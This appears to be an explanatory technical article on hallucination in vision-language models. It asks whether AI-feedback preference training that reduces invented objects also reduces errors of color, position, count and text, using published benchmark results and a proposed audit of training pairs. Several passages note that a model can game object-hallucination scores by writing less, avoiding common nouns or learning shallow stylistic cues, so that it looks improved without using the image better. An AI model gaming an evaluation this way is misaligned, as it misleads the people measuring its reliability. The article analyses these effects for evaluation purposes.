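# Does AI-feedback training that reduces invented objects also reduce errors of color, position, count and text?

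## What an object-hallucination score counts and what it leaves out

A vision-language model is an AI system that takes an image and text as input and answers in text. A user might give it a photograph of a street and ask for a description or for the number on a bus. Most such models have a vision encoder, which turns the image into lists of numbers, and a language model, which writes the answer. A smaller network between them, the projector, converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can use. The answers are usually fluent but often partly false. A hallucination is a statement in the answer that the image does not support.

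The best-known kind of error is the invented object. *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning* (Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues, 2018) gives a typical example, in which a captioning program described a woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench, but the photograph had no bench. One remedy is AI feedback, which replaces human judgments in training with those of an AI model. *RLAIF-V* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) used it to cut one model's rate of invented objects by 80.7% on a standard test. But a description that names only real objects can still get their colors, number, position and lettering wrong, and the standard tests don't measure those errors.

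### Kinds of error

| Kind of error | What the answer gets wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Object error | It names an object that is not in the image | A bench, where there is none |
| Attribute error | It gives a present object a wrong color, material, state or other property | A blue dress described as red |
| Relation error | It states a wrong position or interaction between present objects | A cup "on the table" that is on the floor |
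| Counting error | It states a wrong number of present objects | "Two cars" where there is one |
| Text error | It misreads or invents words or digits that appear in the image | House number 18 read as 81 |

Invented fine details can fall under several of these kinds of error. The answer includes a specific detail, such as the brand of a distant watch, that the image is too coarse to show.

Researchers draw the boundaries between error types differently. Several of the examples above follow the taxonomy in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), which classifies wrong counts and some wrong positions as attribute errors. *HalluScope* (2026) labels wrong counts and wrong comparisons of quantities separately. *Overview of SHROOM-Visions 2026* (Vázquez, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a hallucination-detection competition that used five labels: invention,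 mischaracterization, misread text, miscounting and other. Its "invention" label covers made-up properties and events as well as objects. Anyone comparing two by-type results, meaning separate scores for each kind of error, therefore has to check the definitions first.

Errors about things other than objects are common, and made up more than half of the errors in two collections of model answers. Yu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *RLHF-V*, asked people to correct the false passages in a model's answers to about 1,400 prompts. Objects accounted for 41.2% of the corrections, positions for 20.3%, numbers for 16.5%, attributes for 10.0% and actions for 5.3%. Athar, Ahsan and Jung (2026), in *SKstars at SHROOM*, report that mischaracterization made up 44.1% of the labels in the competition's English training data and invention 40.4%. The competition's percentages are a poor guide to everyday use,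 because many of the questions were meant to provoke hallucinations and an AI judge picked about half of the answers to balance the labels.

### Training on another model's judgments

AI-feedback training starts from a prompt, here an image plus an instruction such as "Describe this picture in detail". The trainers sample several answers from the model, and these differ because generation is partly random. A model or tool called the labeler then scores the answers. In *RLAIF-V*, for example, Yu and colleagues have it check one claim at a time. The trainers use the scores to form preference pairs, each with two answers to the same prompt, one marked as better. They train the model on these pairs and may repeat the process with new answers from the improved model.

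For the training step many groups use direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced in a paper of that name. Earlier methods first trained a separate reward model to score answers. They then used reinforcement learning to push the language model toward high scores without letting it drift too far from its starting point. Rafailov and colleagues showed that the best model under such a scheme fixes the reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Two answers to the same prompt share that term, so it cancels in a comparison, and the trainers can skip the reward model and work on the pairs directly. The loss, the quantity that training makes as small as possible, is

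$$\text{loss} = \underset{\text{all pairs}}{\text{average}}\;\Big[-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_w) - s(y_l)\,]\big)\Big], \qquad \text{where } s(y) = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, including the image, $y_w$ is the better answer and $y_l$ is the worse one. The quantity $s(y)$ measures how much more likely answer $y$ has become since training began. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the probability under a frozen copy from before training. The constant $\beta$ controls how far training can move the model from that copy. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, maps any number to a value between 0 and 1.

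At the start the two models are identical, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0) = \log 2$, or about 0.69. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.5, as in *RLHF-V*, and training doubles the probability of the better answer and halves that of the worse one. The expression inside $\sigma$ becomes $0.5\,(\log 2 + \log 2) \approx 0.69$, which makes $\sigma$ 2/3, and the loss falls to about 0.41. Each update makes the better answer more likely and the worse one less likely. The update's weight shrinks as the model comes to rank the pair correctly, in this case from 1/2 to 1/3.

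The formula has no term for objects, colors or numbers, so the model can learn about them only from the labeler's choice of the better answer. Even if the labeler notices only invented objects, the loss acts on every word of both answers, so a wrong color in the worse answer also becomes less likely. But if wrong colors appear just as often in the better answers, the two effects should roughly cancel over many pairs.

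### How the tests count objects

The oldest of the common measures is CHAIR, short for Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance, which Rohrbach and colleagues proposed in 2018. It has two versions:

$$\text{CHAIR}_I = \frac{\text{invented object mentions}}{\text{all object mentions}} \qquad \text{CHAIR}_S = \frac{\text{answers with at least one invented object}}{\text{all answers}}$$

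The caption with the bench mentions a person, a cell phone and a bench, one of which is not in the image. $\text{CHAIR}_I$, the share of object mentions that are wrong, is therefore 1/3. $\text{CHAIR}_S$, the share of answers that contain an object error, is 1 for this single caption.

Computing these scores requires a fixed list of object names, called the object vocabulary. CHAIR's list comes from COCO, a collection of photographs in which annotators labeled 80 kinds of object. The program splits a caption into words, makes plurals singular and uses a list of synonyms to map words such as "player" to "person". Another rule stops "hot dog" from counting as a dog. The program then looks for each object in both the COCO labels and a set of human-written captions for the same image. It needs both because COCO labels dining tables, but people also write "table" for a coffee table. With the labels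 alone, the program would count that correct mention as an invention. Words outside the vocabulary count in neither the numerator nor the denominator of the fraction.

Object HalBench applies the same idea to long descriptions. In Yu and colleagues' version, described in *RLHF-V*, the model under test describes 300 COCO images in response to eight different prompts that ask for detail. Instead of using word matching, the benchmark has ChatGPT list the objects in each description, with instructions to leave out properties such as color and material. The mention-level rate is the number of falsely mentioned COCO objects divided by all mentions of COCO objects. The response-level rate is the number of answers with an invented object divided by the number of answers that mention any COCO object. This denominator differs slightly from CHAIR's.

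Object-hallucination rates also depend on how much a model writes. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, gave LLaVA, an early open model, two instructions that mean nearly the same thing. LLaVA had a $\text{CHAIR}_I$ of 10.5% when asked for "a short caption" and 18.8% when asked for "a brief description", with text about 40% longer. A model can therefore improve its score by writing less. The usual check is coverage, the share of the objects in the image that an answer mentions. The evaluation in *ReWEIGH the Evidence* (2026) includes coverage alongside CHAIR, still with the original vocabulary.

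Li and colleagues designed their own test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), so that length would not matter. It has six questions, such as "Is there a dog in the image?", for each of 500 COCO images. Half the questions are about objects that are present. The absent objects are chosen in one of three ways: at random, from the most frequent objects in the whole collection, or from the objects that most often appear with those in the image. The third way generally produces the hardest questions.

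POPE scores also need careful reading, because a model that answers yes to every question gets an F1 score of 66.7 with only 50% accuracy. F1 combines the share of the model's yes answers that are right (half, in this case) with the share of present objects it finds (all of them). LLaVA was close to this in 2023, when it answered yes to at least 95% of the questions and had F1 scores of 67 to 69. Li and colleagues explicitly left number, attributes and position to future work.

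### One caption, five errors, a score of zero

A photograph shows three black dogs sitting to the right of a blue bus marked 24. A model writes, "Two brown dogs sit to the left of a red bus marked 42." The caption is wrong about the number of dogs, their color and position, and the color and number of the bus. CHAIR finds two objects in the caption, dog and bus, and both are in the photograph, so it counts no errors. The table gives the scores for this caption and three variants.

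| Caption | False statements | $\text{CHAIR}_I$ | $\text{CHAIR}_S$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two brown dogs sit to the left of a red bus marked 42. | 5 | 0/2 = 0 | 0 |
| Two brown dogs sit to the left of a red bus marked 42, near a mailbox. | 6 | 0/2 = 0 | 0 |
| Two brown dogs sit to the left of a red bus marked 42, near a bench. | 6 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Three black dogs sit to the right of a blue bus marked 24, near a bench. | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |

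The program turns "dogs" into "dog" before it compares anything, so the count is lost. It skips "brown", "red", "left" and "42" because they are not object names. Object HalBench would also give a score of zero, because ChatGPT's list would also contain only a dog and a bus. On POPE, a model that made all five mistakes could still answer correctly that there is a dog and that there is a bus.

The photograph contains no mailbox, so mentioning one is an object error, but the score stays at zero because mailboxes are not among COCO's 80 object categories. The last caption's only mistake is a bench, which is among them, so that caption scores worse than the second, which has six mistakes.

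A wider vocabulary would catch the mailbox. *ALOHa* (Petryk, Chan and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed list with a language model that extracts objects from the caption, then matches them to reference objects by similarity of meaning. On nocaps, a set of images with many objects beyond COCO's, it caught 30.8% more invented objects than CHAIR did. But it still measures only objects, so it would miss the wrong colors, count, position and bus number.

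### Would a better object score carry over?

Transfer occurs when training aimed at one kind of error also reduces another. There is a decent argument for expecting it here. Rohrbach and colleagues compared the mistakes of captioning programs with the guesses of a language model that saw only the preceding words. The programs that hallucinated most tended to make the mistakes the language model would have made. For example, after "a plate of food with broccoli and a", they wrote "fork" whether or not the image showed one. Training against invented objects might teach a model to rely more on the image and less on which words usually come next, in which case it should also stop calling a green banana yellow.

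The same habit also supports the opposite prediction. Across four models, Li and colleagues found that roughly half of the invented objects were among the ten most frequent in COCO, and about 70% were among the top thirty. A model could therefore improve its score a lot by becoming reluctant to write "person", "chair" and a couple of dozen other nouns, without using the image any better. In *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues warn that the two answers in a pair differ in shallow features, such as how often certain words occur, as well as in truthfulness, and that the model can learn the shallow features instead. Measuring coverage would detect the crudest avoidance, because the model would leave out real chairs too, but it would not show whether the model had become any better at colors.

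If a model's vision encoder does not pass on the color of a bus, paying more attention to the image will not recover it. In *A Comprehensive Analysis for Visual Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that a 7-billion-parameter LLaVA answered 85–87% of POPE's questions correctly, but only 65% of similar questions about attributes and 68% about relations. They also tested whether CLIP, the vision encoder inside LLaVA, could match images to true rather than false sentences. It was right 83–87% of the time on objects and about 60% of the time on attributes and relations. This test probably understates what the encoder captures, since a larger LLaVA reached 91% on object questions where CLIP alone scored 83%.

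*When Visual Signals Mislead* (Zhang, Zhan and Wang, 2026) is the most direct test of whether language habit explains attribute errors. It asked three small open models whether objects had properties they lacked, in 10,791 cases, then repeated the questions with a blank gray image. If habit caused the errors, the models should have leaned toward yes on the blank image in the same cases they got wrong with the real one. The correlation between that leaning and the errors was weak, from 0.07 to 0.18. The models' scores with the real image correlated with the errors at 0.76 to 0.84, which Zhang and colleagues treat as evidence for a visual cause. But that correlation is nearly guaranteed, because the same score determines whether the model answers yes. The blank image is also an imperfect test of habit, since a model may answer no simply because the object is missing.

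The difference they found between properties is more useful for predicting transfer. Color words that got a yes answer on the blank image also tended to produce more errors on real images (a correlation of 0.42), but materials showed no such link (0.03). Training that weakens language habits might therefore reduce color errors somewhat but hardly reduce material errors, such as confusing leather with denim.

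## Find out which errors the feedback could detect

Whether a drop in invented objects also means fewer errors of color, count or lettering depends first on which errors the labeler could detect. A labeler that only lists objects rates a blue bus and a red bus the same, so training on its judgments can improve colors only as a side effect. Some methods compare lists of objects, while others have a vision-language model check every factual claim in an answer. Readers can usually tell from the description of the labeler which errors it must have missed.

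### A labeler that only counts objects

The narrowest method is CHAIR-DPO, which uses the CHAIR metric itself to label answers. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Object-aware Preference Optimization*, Compagnoni, Caffagni and colleagues (2025) had a model answer each prompt twice. They used the object detector DETR to list the objects in the image by COCO category, and CHAIR's synonym list to match words in both answers to those categories. They labeled the answer with the lower $\text{CHAIR}_I$ as the better one and dropped pairs with equal scores, which removed nearly 90% of the data and left 70,000 pairs for one model and 77,000 for another.

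Dropping tied pairs makes sense because their winners would otherwise be random. With $\beta$ at 0.2, one model's response-level hallucination rate on Object HalBench fell from 47.4% to 11.3% with ties included and to 8.6% without them. But the ties include every pair whose answers mention the same objects equally often and differ only in other ways.

Suppose again that a photograph shows three black dogs and a blue bus, with no bench.

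| First answer | Second answer | $\text{CHAIR}_I$ | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three black dogs sit beside a blue bus. | Three brown dogs sit beside a blue bus. | 0/2 and 0/2 | Tie, so no training pair |
| Three black dogs sit beside a blue bus, near a bench. | Three brown dogs sit beside a blue bus. | 1/3 and 0/2 | The second wins, with the wrong color |
| Three dogs sit beside a bus, near a bench. | Three dogs sit beside a bus, near a bench, and another dog stands behind them. | 1/3 and 1/4 | The second wins, with an extra dog |

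In the first row, the answers differ only in color, so the pair gives no signal. In the second, the invented bench decides which answer wins, and the winner happens to have the wrong color. Such coincidences should roughly cancel out over many pairs.

The third row is worse because the counting error improves the score. $\text{CHAIR}_I$ counts repeated mentions, and the photograph does contain dogs, so the invented fourth dog counts as a correct mention. This makes the bench a smaller share of all object mentions.

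One of the example descriptions in Compagnoni and colleagues' paper has the same problem. Before training, the model described a woman painting a wall and added two other people and a chair, none of them in the picture. Because the picture does contain a person, CHAIR counts only the chair as an error, not the two extra people. After training, the model left out all three. That might be transfer to counting, but the model may also have left them out because the new description is shorter, with three sentences instead of five. One example isn't enough to tell which explanation is right.

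### Pairs built around one object

*HII-DPO* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses the same 80 categories but looks for harder cases. The team started with 8,000 photographs and covered up one kind of object at a time until a detector no longer found it. They had the model describe each edited image ten times and kept the image if at least five descriptions still mentioned the missing object. Typical missing objects were sinks in bathrooms and boats on waterfronts.

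Yang and colleagues built each training pair from the beginning of a description and two possible next sentences. One sentence named only objects that the detector, GroundingDINO, found in the edited image, and the other named at least one object that it did not find. GroundingDINO can search for any object name, but they limited their work to COCO's categories to keep detection precise and the results reproducible. The photographs came from Visual Genome, whose annotations cover many more kinds of object, but the labeler did not use those annotations.

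The synonym list makes other errors undetectable. It maps "beagle", "chihuahua" and "rottweiler" to "dog", so an answer can name the wrong breed without penalty. It also maps "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl" to "person", "canoe" and "yacht" to "boat", and "street light" to "traffic light". Some of these mistakes matter to users. For example, a blind person who asks whether a crossing has a traffic light could be misled by an answer that mistakes a street light for one.

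Using single sentences made the object signal less noisy. Pairs of whole answers reduced the response-level rate on Object HalBench from 52.7% to 12.5%, while pairs that differed in one sentence reduced it to 4.0%. Yang and colleagues also credit the larger number of pairs they could get from each image. But an error in the shared beginning, such as a wrong color, appears in both answers and cancels out of the DPO loss. A wrong color can affect training only if it is in the final sentence, and even then the labeler does not check it.

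A third method, oDPO, changes the image and keeps the answer the same. He, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, took a prompt and its answer, found the object that the conversation mentioned most often, and erased it from a copy of the image. They then trained the model to find the answer more likely with the original image than with the edited one. In the notation used for DPO, the main part of the loss for one example is

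$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y \text{ with the original image}) - s(y \text{ with the object erased})\,]\big)$$

In their example, the question is what color a cat is, and the answer is gray. The original image shows the gray cat, and the edited image shows no cat. Neither shows a cat of another color, so the model can satisfy this preference just by checking whether there is a cat. A second term in the loss raises the probability of the answer given the original image. This favors "gray" over other colors, but only as ordinary training on correct answers does, without a wrong answer for contrast.

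He and colleagues report scores by question type on MMHal-Bench, a test of 96 questions in eight categories, graded by GPT-4. The 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 gained most on "adversarial" questions, those about things that are not in the image, where its score rose from 1.17 to 3.08. Its attribute score rose from 3.00 to 3.33, but ordinary DPO on the same data reached 3.25, so erasing objects added little. Its counting score rose from 2.25 to 2.33, and its relations score fell from 2.00 to 1.75. Each category has only about 12 questions, so those last two changes amount to one point and three points in total, too little to support any conclusion.

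### Checking answers against written notes

HA-DPO can detect more errors because its labeler, GPT-4, works from sentences about the image as well as object names. *Beyond Hallucinations* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used 2,000 images from Visual Genome, where people had described many regions of each image and recorded objects, attributes and relationships. A vision-language model wrote a detailed description of each image. GPT-4 checked this description against all the human notes for contradictions and wrote a corrected version. Training used the correction as the preferred answer and the original as the rejected one.

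GPT-4 could therefore correct "red bus" to "blue bus" if an annotator had noted the bus's color. Visual Genome averages 21 objects, 18 attributes and 18 relationships per image. That is less than one attribute per object, so GPT-4 often can't check color or material against the notes. It can check a number on a bus only if an annotator copied it down, and it may have to piece together a count from notes on overlapping regions.

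When the notes leave out a fact, GPT-4 may let a false detail pass because nothing contradicts it, or remove a true one because nothing supports it. Zhao and colleagues checked GPT-4's verdicts on about 250 sentences from three models. Of the sentences that GPT-4 marked as hallucinated, 88.8% really were, and it caught 89.4% of the hallucinated sentences. When people added missing facts to the notes, the first figure rose to 97.8%, so most of the false alarms came from gaps in the notes. Both figures pool all kinds of error, so they can't be used to tell whether GPT-4 was as good at counts as at objects.

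The researchers also had GPT-4 rewrite both answers in each pair. Without this step, the better answers were in GPT-4's style and the worse ones in the model's own, so the model learned the difference in style and eventually just repeated the same word or sentence. The final dataset had about 16,000 pairs, including the rewritten versions and a set of question-and-answer pairs made from them.

### Checking one claim at a time

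RLAIF-V needs neither an object list nor written notes, because its labeler looks at the image. Yu and colleagues built the feedback in these steps:

1. The model answers the same prompt several times, with different random seeds. All the answers come from one model, so they tend to share a style.
2. A language model splits each answer into short factual claims, such as "The clock reads around 11:20", and leaves out opinions.
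3. The same language model turns each claim into a yes/no question: "Does the clock read around 11:20?"
4. The labeler, a vision-language model, receives the image and the question. The program reads off the probability that the labeler answers yes, $p_{\text{yes}}$, and the probability that it answers no, $p_{\text{no}}$.
5. If $p_{\text{no}}$ is greater than $p_{\text{yes}}$, the claim counts as rejected. The answer's score is minus the number of rejected claims.
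6. Any two answers with different scores can form a pair, with the higher score as the better answer. The researchers kept at most two pairs per prompt and dropped some with very short winners, so that better and worse answers had nearly the same average length.

The example below uses the earlier caption with five errors, "Two brown dogs sit to the left of a red bus marked 42." Its probabilities are invented.

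| Question | $p_{\text{yes}}$ | $p_{\text{no}}$ | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are there two dogs? | 0.55 | 0.42 | Accepted |
| Are the dogs brown? | 0.20 | 0.77 | Rejected |
| Are the dogs to the left of the bus? | 0.60 | 0.37 | Accepted |
| Is the bus red? | 0.05 | 0.93 | Rejected |
| Is the bus marked 42? | 0.51 | 0.46 | Accepted |

The caption's score is −2. Suppose a second answer gets all five details right but adds a bench and a mailbox that are not in the image, and the labeler rejects both. Its score is also −2, so the two answers tie and don't form a preference pair, although the caption has five errors and the second answer has two.

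Any kind of claim can lower the score, including one about a color or a number on a bus. But the score doesn't show which kind of claim failed, so −2 can mean two wrong colors or two invented objects. Someone who has only the final pairs can't tell how much of the feedback was about colors. FGAIF, another AI-feedback method, keeps this information by sorting claims into objects, attributes and relations before scoring them.

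If the language model doesn't split "There are two brown dogs" into separate claims, a single "no" covers both the color and the number. Splitting also makes the labeler's task easier. When Yu and colleagues had the labeler grade whole answers, people agreed with 66.7% of the resulting pairs, compared with 96.7% when it graded separate claims. Both figures count pairs as agreement when the evaluators thought the two answers equally good. If a fifth of the whole-answer pairs were such ties (a made-up share), the labeler would have been right on only 58% of the rest.

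A labeler can ask about counts and still be bad at counting. In one version of RLAIF-V, a 12-billion-parameter model called OmniLMM served as its own labeler. On MMHal-Bench, it scored 4.92 on attribute questions, 3.42 on relations and 2.42 on counting, so it probably gave better feedback on colors than on numbers.

The prompts also limit which claims the labeler gets to judge. Yu and colleagues took their prompts from many sources, including TextVQA, a set of questions about text in images. Without such prompts, few answers would contain claims about text, so even a labeler that read perfectly would find few text errors to correct.

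### What lies outside each method's reach

| Method | Object vocabulary | Source of the vocabulary | Errors outside its reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHAIR-DPO | 80 categories and their synonyms | COCO's names, with DETR as detector | Other objects; all attributes, relations, counts and text |
| HII-DPO | 80 categories and their synonyms | COCO's names, with GroundingDINO as detector | The same as for CHAIR-DPO |
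| oDPO | Objects that the conversation mentions and that have an outline to erase | Object masks | Wrong colors, positions, counts and text, since no pair contrasts a right value with a wrong one |
| HA-DPO | Open, about 21 objects per image | Visual Genome's notes | Whatever the annotators did not write down |
| RLAIF-V | Open | The answers themselves | Nothing by rule; in practice, whatever the labeler misjudges or the splitting step loses |

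The human corrections in *RLHF-V* give a rough idea of how much the object-only methods miss. The answers came from a model called Muffin and averaged 64 words, with 2.65 corrected passages each. The last column is 2.65 multiplied by each kind of error's share of the corrections.

| Kind of correction | Share | Passages per 100 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Objects | 41.2% | 109 |
| Positions | 20.3% | 54 |
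| Numbers | 16.5% | 44 |
| Attributes | 10.0% | 27 |
| Actions | 5.3% | 14 |
| Other | 6.8% | 18 |

A labeler limited to objects could have caught at most 109 of these roughly 265 errors, and fewer if it covered only COCO's categories. But the mix of errors varies from model to model. In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues compared models by their scores in the eight MMHal-Bench categories. The correlation between Muffin's scores and LLaVA-1.5's was −0.09, so the categories that were hard for one were not reliably hard for the other. A breakdown of Muffin's errors is therefore weak evidence about the errors in another model's training pairs.

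For AI-labeled pairs, you can sometimes tell from the method's design which errors the pairs differ in. CHAIR-DPO and HII-DPO select only pairs whose two responses differ in object errors, as judged by the labeler. In HA-DPO and RLAIF-V, the mix of error types depends on what the model got wrong and what the labeler caught. If the developers have not published a breakdown, you can get one by examining a sample of pairs.

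### How to audit a set of pairs

The audit needs the training pairs, the images and a few people to read them.

1. Draw a random sample from the final training set, after all filtering, and hide which answer the labeler preferred.
2. With the image in view, list the false statements in both answers and sort them by kind. Keep objects inside the labeler's vocabulary apart from those outside it.
3. For each kind, find the pairs in which one answer has more errors than the other. Their fraction of the sample is the share for that kind.
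4. Reveal the labeler's choices. Among the pairs from step 3, the fraction in which the preferred answer has fewer errors of that kind is the labeler's accuracy, $a$.

With $N$ pairs in the whole training set, about $N \times \text{share} \times a$ of them push the model in the right direction on that kind of error, and $N \times \text{share} \times (1-a)$ push it in the wrong one. The difference is

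$$\text{net correct pairs} = N \times \text{share} \times (2a - 1)$$

An accuracy of 0.5 gives zero for any number of pairs, because right and wrong choices cancel out. Below 0.5, the result is negative, and training on the pairs should make that kind of error more common.

Here is an example for a training set of 20,000 pairs, with all the numbers invented. The shares add up to more than 100% because a pair can differ in more than one way.

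| Kind of error | Share | Accuracy $a$ | Net correct pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object | 60% | 0.90 | 9,600 |
| Attribute | 30% | 0.70 | 2,400 |
| Relation | 20% | 0.60 | 800 |
| Counting | 15% | 0.55 | 300 |
| Text | 2% | 0.50 | 0 |

Objects have four times as many differing pairs as counts but 32 times as many net correct pairs, because the labeler is also much more accurate on objects. Collecting more pairs of the same sort would help little with counting. Doubling the dataset would add 300 net correct count pairs, while raising the labeler's accuracy on counts from 0.55 to 0.75 would add 1,200.

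The small numbers in the table are also the least certain. In a sample of 300 pairs, only 45 would differ in counting errors. The 95% range for an accuracy of 0.55 would then be about 0.40 to 0.70, and the range for the net figure about −600 to 1,200, so the audit could not establish whether the feedback on counts helped or hurt. Only six pairs would differ in text errors, which is too few to be useful.

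For rare kinds of error, it is better to estimate the share from the random sample and the accuracy from extra pairs chosen for the purpose, such as pairs in which both answers contain a number. About 400 differing pairs are enough to measure $a$ to within five percentage points. If the training set doesn't contain that many, the auditors can change one digit or one color in a correct answer and run the labeler on both versions. A tie means the labeler missed the change, as CHAIR-DPO's labeler always would. These planted errors may be easier to catch than the model's own, which tend to be plausible.

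Published accuracy figures can stand in for $a$ if they measure something close to it. HA-DPO creates a pair when GPT-4 marks a sentence as false and rewrites it. Of the marked sentences, 88.8% really were false, which is a reasonable estimate of $a$ for all errors together if the rewriting introduced no mistakes. This makes $2a - 1$ about 0.78. Errors that GPT-4 missed usually remain in both answers, so they reduce the share but don't affect $a$. RLAIF-V's 96.7% is less suitable because it includes ties.

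The formula works best for ranking kinds of error and spotting those with almost no signal. It can't predict how far each error rate will fall, because it gives every pair the same weight, while the DPO loss gives more weight to pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Another reason is that a misread digit is a tiny part of a 60-word answer.

Auditors should also measure $a$ for errors that the labeler can't detect. An answer with fewer invented objects may also have fewer wrong colors, perhaps because it stayed closer to the image. In that case $a$ for colors would be above 0.5 in a CHAIR-DPO dataset, even though the method doesn't check colors, and some transfer would be likely. But the preferred answer may also have fewer wrong colors because it mentions fewer colors, so auditors should count the correct colors too. If the preferred answers have fewer correct colors as well as fewer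 wrong ones, training on these pairs will mostly teach the model to leave colors out.

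## Compare the object rate with the rate for all errors

The quickest way to check a claimed gain is to compare how far two rates fell in testing: the share of answers with an invented object and the share with any error. Test results are easier to find than training pairs, which many developers don't publish, and an audit of the pairs only predicts what a model should learn.

In *RLAIF-V*, Yu and colleagues measured both rates for two models trained on claim-by-claim feedback. LLaVA 1.5 7B learned from a larger model's judgments, and OmniLMM 12B learned from its own judgments. The object rates come from Object HalBench, which checks long descriptions against COCO's 80 categories. The rates for all errors come from MHumanEval, in which people check the answers to 146 prompts for any hallucination.

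| Base model | Answers with | Before | After | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | an invented object | 54.5% | 10.5% | 81% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | any error | 67.1% | 44.5% | 34% |
| OmniLMM 12B | an invented object | 19.4% | 4.5% | 77% |
| OmniLMM 12B | any error | 52.7% | 35.6% | 32% |

People found errors in more than four in ten of the trained LLaVA's answers, though its object rate alone might suggest about one in ten. The number of flawed answers fell from 98 to 65 for LLaVA and from 77 to 52 for OmniLMM. With only 146 answers, the 95% range for LLaVA's final rate is about 36% to 53%. An earlier version of the paper gave the trained LLaVA an object rate of 8.5% and a rate for all errors of 37.7%, so a difference of a few points between two methods on these tests means little.

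### Why the two rates fell by different amounts

Part of the gap is arithmetic, because an answer that loses its invented bench but keeps a wrong color still counts as flawed. If errors are spread at random over the answers, the average number of errors per answer is

$$\text{errors per answer} = -\ln(1 - \text{share of answers with an error})$$

With this correction, LLaVA's rate for all errors falls by 47%, from 1.11 to 0.59, and its rate for invented objects falls by 86%, from 0.79 to 0.11. The correction is rough because errors tend to cluster in some answers, and it narrows the gap between the two reductions only slightly.

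There are three other possible explanations. Other kinds of error, or invented objects outside COCO's categories, may have survived the training. The two tests also use different prompts and judges. *RLAIF-V*'s results can't separate these explanations, because the annotators recorded only whether each answer had an error. But in *RLHF-V*, Yu and colleagues had people label the kinds of error on MHumanEval as well. The team trained Muffin on human corrections of its answers, and the trained model is also called RLHF-V.

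Different prompts may explain the gap between the two rates. MHumanEval takes 50 prompts that ask for descriptions from Object HalBench and 96 questions from MMHal-Bench, most of which need only a few words in reply. A short answer about the number of cars, for example, leaves little room to invent other objects. If these questions caused the gap, it should disappear on the 50 descriptions. For *RLHF-V*, people also judged the answers to the 96 questions as a separate test. Assuming both tests used the same labels, subtracting the errors on those questions from the MHumanEval total gives the result for the descriptions.

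| Model | Flawed answers, all 146 | Flawed answers, 96 questions | Flawed answers, 50 descriptions | Object HalBench rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muffin | 109 | 66 | 43 (86%) | 50.5% |
| RLHF-V | 81 | 50 | 31 (62%) | 12.2% |

The gap between the two rates remains. After training, people found errors in 62% of the descriptions, while 12% of the answers were flagged for an invented object on Object HalBench. The short questions therefore can't be the main explanation for the gap, at least for this model.

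MHumanEval's labelers could mark any invented object, even one without a COCO category. The share of answers in which they marked an object error fell by 35%, compared with 76% on Object HalBench. Some of that difference may come from the short questions.

A cleaner comparison uses AMBER, an automatic test that also asks for descriptions but recognizes 337 kinds of object. *Mitigating Object Hallucinations via Sentence-Level Early Intervention* (Peng, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports results on both tests for LLaVA 1.5 7B before and after RLAIF-V training. The share of answers with an invented object fell by 85% on Object HalBench (from 52.7% to 7.8%) but by only 56% on AMBER (from 35.5% to 15.7%). We would expect a smaller drop on AMBER if training removed a smaller share of the invented objects outside COCO's list than of those on it.

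AMBER also raises some false alarms. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023) warn in *AMBER* that their program can mistake the "water" in "water bottle" for an invented object, or the color orange for a fruit. Better training would not remove these mistakes.

Of RLHF-V's 146 answers, 81 were flawed. Object errors appeared in 32 of these, and the other 49 had none. Those 49, about a third of all the answers, would still have been wrong even if training had removed every invented object, including those outside COCO's list. At least 17 of the 49 had no position or number error either, so they must have had some other kind of error, such as a wrong color or action.

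Other kinds of error therefore explain much of the gap for RLHF-V, and the limited vocabulary probably explains some of the rest. RLAIF-V started from different models, but the same human labels exist for a 13-billion-parameter LLaVA 1.5 without feedback training. Of its 89 flawed answers, 45 contained an object error. If the 7-billion-parameter version is similar, removing every invented object and no other errors could clear up to half of its flawed answers. RLAIF-V cleared a third, reducing the rate from 67.1% to 44.5%. That reduction could have come entirely from objects, so it isn't evidence that the model got better at colors, positions or counts.

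### What the human labels show by kind of error

RLHF-V reduced other kinds of errors as well as object errors. The table gives the share of MHumanEval answers with each kind of error. The middle column shows Muffin after fine-tuning on VQAv2, a large set of questions about images with human-written answers, but before any training on feedback.

| Answers with | Muffin | After VQAv2 only | RLHF-V |
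|---|---|---|---|
| an object error | 33.6% | 34.3% | 21.9% |
| a position error | 16.4% | 17.1% | 7.5% |
| a number error | 26.0% | 17.1% | 14.4% |
| any error | 74.7% | 65.1% | 55.5% |

Position errors fell by 54% and number errors by 45% relative to Muffin, both more than object errors. The feedback came from people, and more than a third of their corrections concerned positions and numbers, so this is not a case of transfer from objects. The result shows that feedback on several kinds of error can accompany improvement on several kinds.

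The feedback may not account for all of the improvement, because Yu and colleagues also changed other parts of the training. Besides adding the VQAv2 step, they stopped cropping training images at random and used a version of DPO that gives corrected passages five times the weight of unchanged text. The VQAv2 step alone reduced the answers with a number error from 38 to 25, and the feedback then reduced them to 21. VQAv2 contains many "how many" questions, which may explain the first drop. For objects and positions, all of the improvement came after the VQAv2 step.

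A gain of four answers is also within the variation between versions of the recipe. A model trained with ordinary DPO on the same corrections made number errors in 17 answers instead of 21, but position errors in 17 instead of 11. The feedback probably helped with counting, but these results can't show by how much.

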